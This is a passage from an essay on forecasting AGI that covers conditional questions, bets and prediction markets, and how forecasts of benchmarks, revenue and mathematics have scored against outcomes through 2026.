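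An indicator also provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive unless people who disagree about the date predict different values for the indicator. If one person expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, but both expect AI companies' revenue to double next year, the revenue figures can't help to choose between their views. They might disagree more about how much AI research will run without people. If the first gives some level of automation a 60% chance by the end of 2027 and the second gives it 20%, reaching that level by then should triple the odds in favour of the earlier date. They need to state these probabilities beforehand, because otherwise both can say afterwards that they expected the result.

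### Conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because knowing that some event has a 20% chance doesn't show them what their decisions would change. They recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would vary with different investments or diplomatic strategies.

Answers to conditional questions are easy to misread, because a condition can be evidence about the world as well as affect it. For example, a government might be considering a limit on training runs when AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. It would adopt the limit with 80% probability if progress is fast and 20% if it's slow.

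| | Chance of adopting the limit | AGI by 2032 with the limit | AGI by 2032 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The limit makes early AGI less likely in both cases. But a correct forecaster would give AGI by 2032 a 33% chance if the government adopts the limit (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%) and only 20% if it doesn't (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%). An official who compared those two numbers would think the limit brings AGI closer. To estimate a policy's effect, forecasters have to compare the outcomes with and without it at the same rate of progress, and only one of those outcomes will happen.

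### Scenarios that people can grade

*AI 2027* tells a story month by month and includes specific predictions so that it can be checked later. It makes more sense to grade these predictions separately than to expect the whole story to come true. If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, convert the scenario's numerical predictions into a pace of progress. If progress predicted to take eight months takes twelve, the pace is 8/12, or about 67% of the predicted pace. This is more informative than marking the prediction wrong, because a scenario that is right about the direction but too fast can still help to date later events. The method works less well for predictions without a scale, such as whether a government nationalises AI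 research.

Traders have also bet on individual claims. Manifold's market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* at one point gave a 70% chance that the leading AI company would have $45 billion of revenue in 2026 and a 62% chance that the mainstream view of AI would shift from hype to "the next big thing". Company accounts can settle the revenue claim, but people who read the same newspapers might disagree about whether the mainstream view had shifted.

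Graders can also commit in advance to what would change their verdicts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. This makes it harder for the grader to reinterpret the essay as events unfold.

### Bets and markets

A bet needs wording that both an optimist and a sceptic will accept. In 2002, Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000 for charity. Three judges will question the machine and three people in writing, for two hours each. To pass, the machine has to convince at least two judges that it's human, and the judges have to rank it at least as human as two of the three people. When Manifold's *AGI When?* opened as a market on a similar test, Metaculus users gave an 88% chance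 that a machine would pass Kurzweil and Kapor's version before 2030.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing reliable programs of more than 10,000 lines and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks are varied enough that a single narrow breakthrough can't settle the bet, but judges will have to decide what counts as "Nobel-calibre". In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" by the end of 2025. Since he helped write the tasks and was still unsure of the count, the final count may be disputed too.

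Betting odds also indicate how confident the bettors are. The two men agreed on ten to one, and someone who risks $10 to win $1 should think the chance of winning is above 10/11, or 91%. An even bet shows only which outcome each side considers more likely. However, a bet with clear terms can still test the wrong thing. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as well as he does, which a program could do while being useless at everything else.

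Prediction markets let many people bet at once and change their positions as news arrives. They work best when the event is close, because a trader's money is otherwise tied up for years. Suppose a contract that pays $1 at the end of 2050 if AGI has not arrived sells for 10 cents. A trader who thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then would expect a payout of 50 cents on average. Over 24 years, that is a return of only about 7% a year, which the trader might hope to get from ordinary shares with less risk. The price could therefore stay badly wrong even if many traders knew it.

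AGI also affects the value of the winnings. If it made everyone rich, or led to a catastrophe, an extra dollar afterwards might be worth little. Suppose all traders believe that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date, but value a dollar after AGI at half of what it's worth without AGI. At a price of p, buying a $1 contract on AGI is worthwhile only if

0.6 × 0.5 × (1 − p) > 0.4 × p

which means that p has to be below about 0.43. The market would show 43% although every trader believed 60%. The bias could also go the other way, since people who expect to lose their wages to AI might value a dollar more after AGI, not less. Without knowing what traders expect to do with the money, nobody can work back from the price to the probability.

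Play money doesn't solve these problems. The expected year in Manifold's *AGI When?* market moved from 2034 to 2046 in roughly the year to May 2026, even though AI systems were improving quickly. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies Barnett's stricter conditions, has shown 2036. Any machine that met those conditions would also have passed a demanding Turing test, so a later date for *AGI When?*, which requires only the Turing test, makes little sense unless traders changed their views between the two readings. Sarma and colleagues add that people with a financial stake in AI might try to move prices to influence opinion, which is easiest in markets with few traders.

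### Forecasts without a track record

None of these methods can give forecasters a track record on AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues put this difficulty at the centre of their review. Forecasters can show that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, but only on other questions. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still be bad at judging what those scores mean for AGI. There is also no evidence on how to weigh the forecasts of AI researchers, who often have little practice at forecasting, against those of superforecasters, who know less about the technology.

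Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and markets. Organisers could then give more weight to whoever forecasts best. Such weighting has improved forecasts considerably in other fields, but how to apply the weights to questions decades away is still an open problem. The tournaments can at least identify forecasters who are consistently wrong about the near future.

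*Correction: the last sentence should read "The tournaments could at least identify forecasters who are reliably wrong about the near future."*

A forecast can also change what it predicts. Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling became a target that the industry planned around, which helped to make it true. A widely believed forecast of early AGI could attract money and speed up its development, or alarm governments into slowing it down. In either case, the arrival date would not show whether the forecaster had understood the technology.

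For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments should likewise prepare for several AI futures, including one in which AGI comes soon, and decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. Proposed triggers include AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself and the automation of more than half of AI research.

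Sarma and colleagues warn against attaching automatic responses to such triggers. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to choose a meaningful threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means once AI crosses it. The research trigger already has this problem. Lee, citing Benaich, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development work in August 2026 by the company's own measure, up from less than 1% in February. Whether that is halfway to the trigger depends on what counts as leading the work and whether one company's figure represents the whole field.

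## How the forecasts have scored so far

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. The participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

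The table compares some of their forecasts, and later ones by other people, with what happened. The AI Digest survey asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict that year's progress. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025 | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |
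| XPT experts | October 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold-medal score in July 2025 |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Not by the end of 2025 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | AI solves a major open maths problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI Digest survey | Start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Start of 2025 | 62% on Cybench (hacking contests) | 82% |
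| AI Digest survey | Start of 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Start of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn $16 billion a year between them | $30.4 billion |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | First AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Coding agents spread, general ones saw little use |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Not by September 2025 |
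| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Longest time horizon at 80% success is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
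| Most forecasters | 2025 | No large effect on output or employment by late 2026 | None so far |

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 XPT questions that have resolved. Four of them concern AI's results on tests: the IMO, MATH (competition problems), MMLU, and QuALITY (questions about long texts). On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%.

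AI systems kept improving at the IMO after reaching gold-medal level. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. In July 2026 several AI systems scored the full 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). A year earlier, every model had failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

The participants didn't underestimate progress in every technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median superforecaster predicted $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

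Typical participants also failed to beat a program that extended current trends, or one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the extended trends. The two programs did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes. But on the AI tests, predicting no change would have failed badly.

Other forecasting projects from the same period found similar errors. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters predicted too little progress. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated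 growth in computing power and in the number of publications. AI therefore made more progress with fewer resources than they expected, which fits the later evidence that they had underestimated improvements in algorithms.

### Benchmarks, time horizons and revenue

The AI Digest respondents did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the group's median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. It was too low for Cybench and for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. The respondents expected fast progress, and half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030.

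LEAP's members expected much less progress. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the others. But the AI Digest respondents had already correctly predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Todd also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. His forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was again well above average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

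Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realised that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log odds, the scale behind METR's time horizons, those two gains are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is 0.2. So someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next year will usually guess too low.

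An outdated starting point can cause the same error. In April 2026, LEAP asked panellists to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year, and gave a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos preview with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This passed the public's forecast and came within half an hour of the other two. Todd dates the result to April, when Anthropic announced the model, so the model that doubled the record may already have existed when panellists were given the 1.5-hour baseline.

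The baseline explains only part of the LEAP panel's caution. The panel also estimated when the horizon at 80% success would reach eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, METR's old trend of one doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The median expert must therefore have expected much slower progress than even the old trend. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is closer to that trend.

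Revenue surprised even the people who expected fast progress. The AI Digest survey gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated OpenAI figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold instead of 3.4-fold.

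LEAP's superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two had passed $100 billion by July. Such totals depend on how sales through partners are counted. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI included these sales in full. But the lower figure of $50 billion, added to Todd's September figure of $65 billion for Anthropic, still gives $115 billion, above the forecast. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may turn out to be too high.

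The statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would match superforecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems probably match superforecasters on its own test, so Cowen's prediction was much closer.

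### Mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey asked researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). According to The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. By late November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that mathematicians had resolved with AI's help.

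The researchers' median forecast for a solution was 2054, 29 years away, but the solution came after 21 months. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median of 2054 would mean about a 4% chance of one within the first 21 months.

LEAP's experts were less far off when they answered in August and September 2025, just after AI's gold at the IMO. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) puts the top quarter of experts at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30%. Spread evenly, the median forecast is about 6% a year, and even the top quarter's is only about 10%. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027.

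A few people expected the breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake them at proving theorems by 2030. His listeners took this as a joke because he had only two data points. *Calabi-Yau at 50* now describes his date as conservative. Two data points are still a very poor basis for a forecast, so his success was probably partly luck.

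Many well-informed people failed to predict this. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight. Either these problems needed less insight than people thought, or AI can now supply some of it. Both possibilities weaken the argument that AGI must be decades away because it requires new ideas.

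The famous results make AI look better at typical open problems than it is. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) chose 68 unsolved problems in advance, allowed each model $300 per problem and checked every solution by computer. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), at about $10,000 per solution, and four other models solved none. The test also supplied the questions, and finding ones worth asking is often the harder part of a mathematician's work.

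Still, the solutions are better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's chess victory was, since GPT-6 Astra also has one of the longest time horizons on software tasks. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said it was time to panic if AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who, once AI has done such a thing, pick something else it hasn't done yet. His complaint is fair when applied to people who really did name that sign in advance, though few seem to have written it down with a probability.

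### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

Most of these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but *AI 2027* overestimated it. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that their scenario's numerical predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had predicted that a leading company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October. Counting from the scenario's publication in April, two months of predicted progress took six, a pace of one third. The four-month delay lowers the score this much because the predicted period was so short.

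Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Grouping them by category gave between 58% and 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered the lower figures more informative. With more data, they revised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress from April 2025 onward stays at 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. At 70–90% of that pace, it would arrive between about April 2028 and March 2029. In February, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved their dates about a year later.

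Some of the grades also depend on judgement. The scenario's published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace of the intended curve, but only 66% of the pace of the published one. The second score seems fairer, since readers saw the published forecast. The forecasters also graded AI's contribution to research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025. After METR's report in November, they put it five months ahead of the scenario.

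Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and they could be most generous with those that contained no number. They judged most of these to be on pace. One described AI agents that could order a burrito but struggled to find regular users, and they matched it to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. The numerical grades are easier to trust because anyone can check them in a public spreadsheet, and because they chose a low overall score when they could have defended a higher one.

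Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he examined, although it ran ahead of events. The scenario was published in April 2025. If events move at 80% of the pace it predicted, a milestone it forecast for 20 months later would take 25 months, so the forecast would be only about five months early. By comparison, LEAP's typical forecast for FrontierMath was more than a year late.

### Company leaders' predictions

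Company leaders have also tended to predict too much too soon. In March 2024 Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and change what companies produce. In March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve.

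AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three predictions as missed. Musk's is the clearest failure. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can match top experts at virtually everything sooner than most people do, yet almost a year after his deadline they still thought it had not arrived.

Altman's prediction is hard to grade because he said only that something "may" happen. General-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025, but by September Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $500 million a year. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so for those companies his first prediction seems to have come true, but later than he said. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take between six and 18 months.

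The Ledger has settled five predictions so far and counts only one as a hit. It deliberately collects the loudest claims, so its hit rate doesn't represent forecasters in general. The hit is Yudkowsky's side of a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano on whether AI would win IMO gold by 2025. The bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought gold more likely than Christiano did, not that he expected it to happen.

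In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger counts this forecast as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice, but it doesn't establish whether the software could read scans better than people.

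Wladawsky-Berger reports that industry leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, so most of their boldest predictions can still come true.

### From short-range accuracy to AGI

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. People used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Being right about output and employment doesn't help much in choosing between forecasters, because Todd, who saw a significant chance of AGI by 2030, also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

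The errors about benchmarks are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than they appear, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all four XPT results on AI. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities for them would multiply to about one in 32,000 and the experts' to one in 500, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to one. If instead a single event, unexpectedly fast progress, decided all four, and the experts gave it 25% and the superforecasters 10%, the results would favour the experts by only 2.5 to one. The actual strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two figures. For the same reason, the many benchmark and revenue forecasts that have proved too low since 2025 are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

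So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions hasn't been a way to tell whose long-range views to trust. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Some of the disagreement is about how well benchmarks indicate progress toward AGI. According to Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades and considers benchmarks a poorer guide to it than Lifland does. Forecasting FrontierMath scores correctly can't settle that dispute, because nobody has yet seen which scores come with AGI.

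The XPT participants' forecasts of AGI also varied with the question asked. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the median chance of AGI by 2070 was only 13%. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform society as profoundly as that would. Still, the gap is a reason to treat both numbers as rough.

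The Bostrom question has its first deadline in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.
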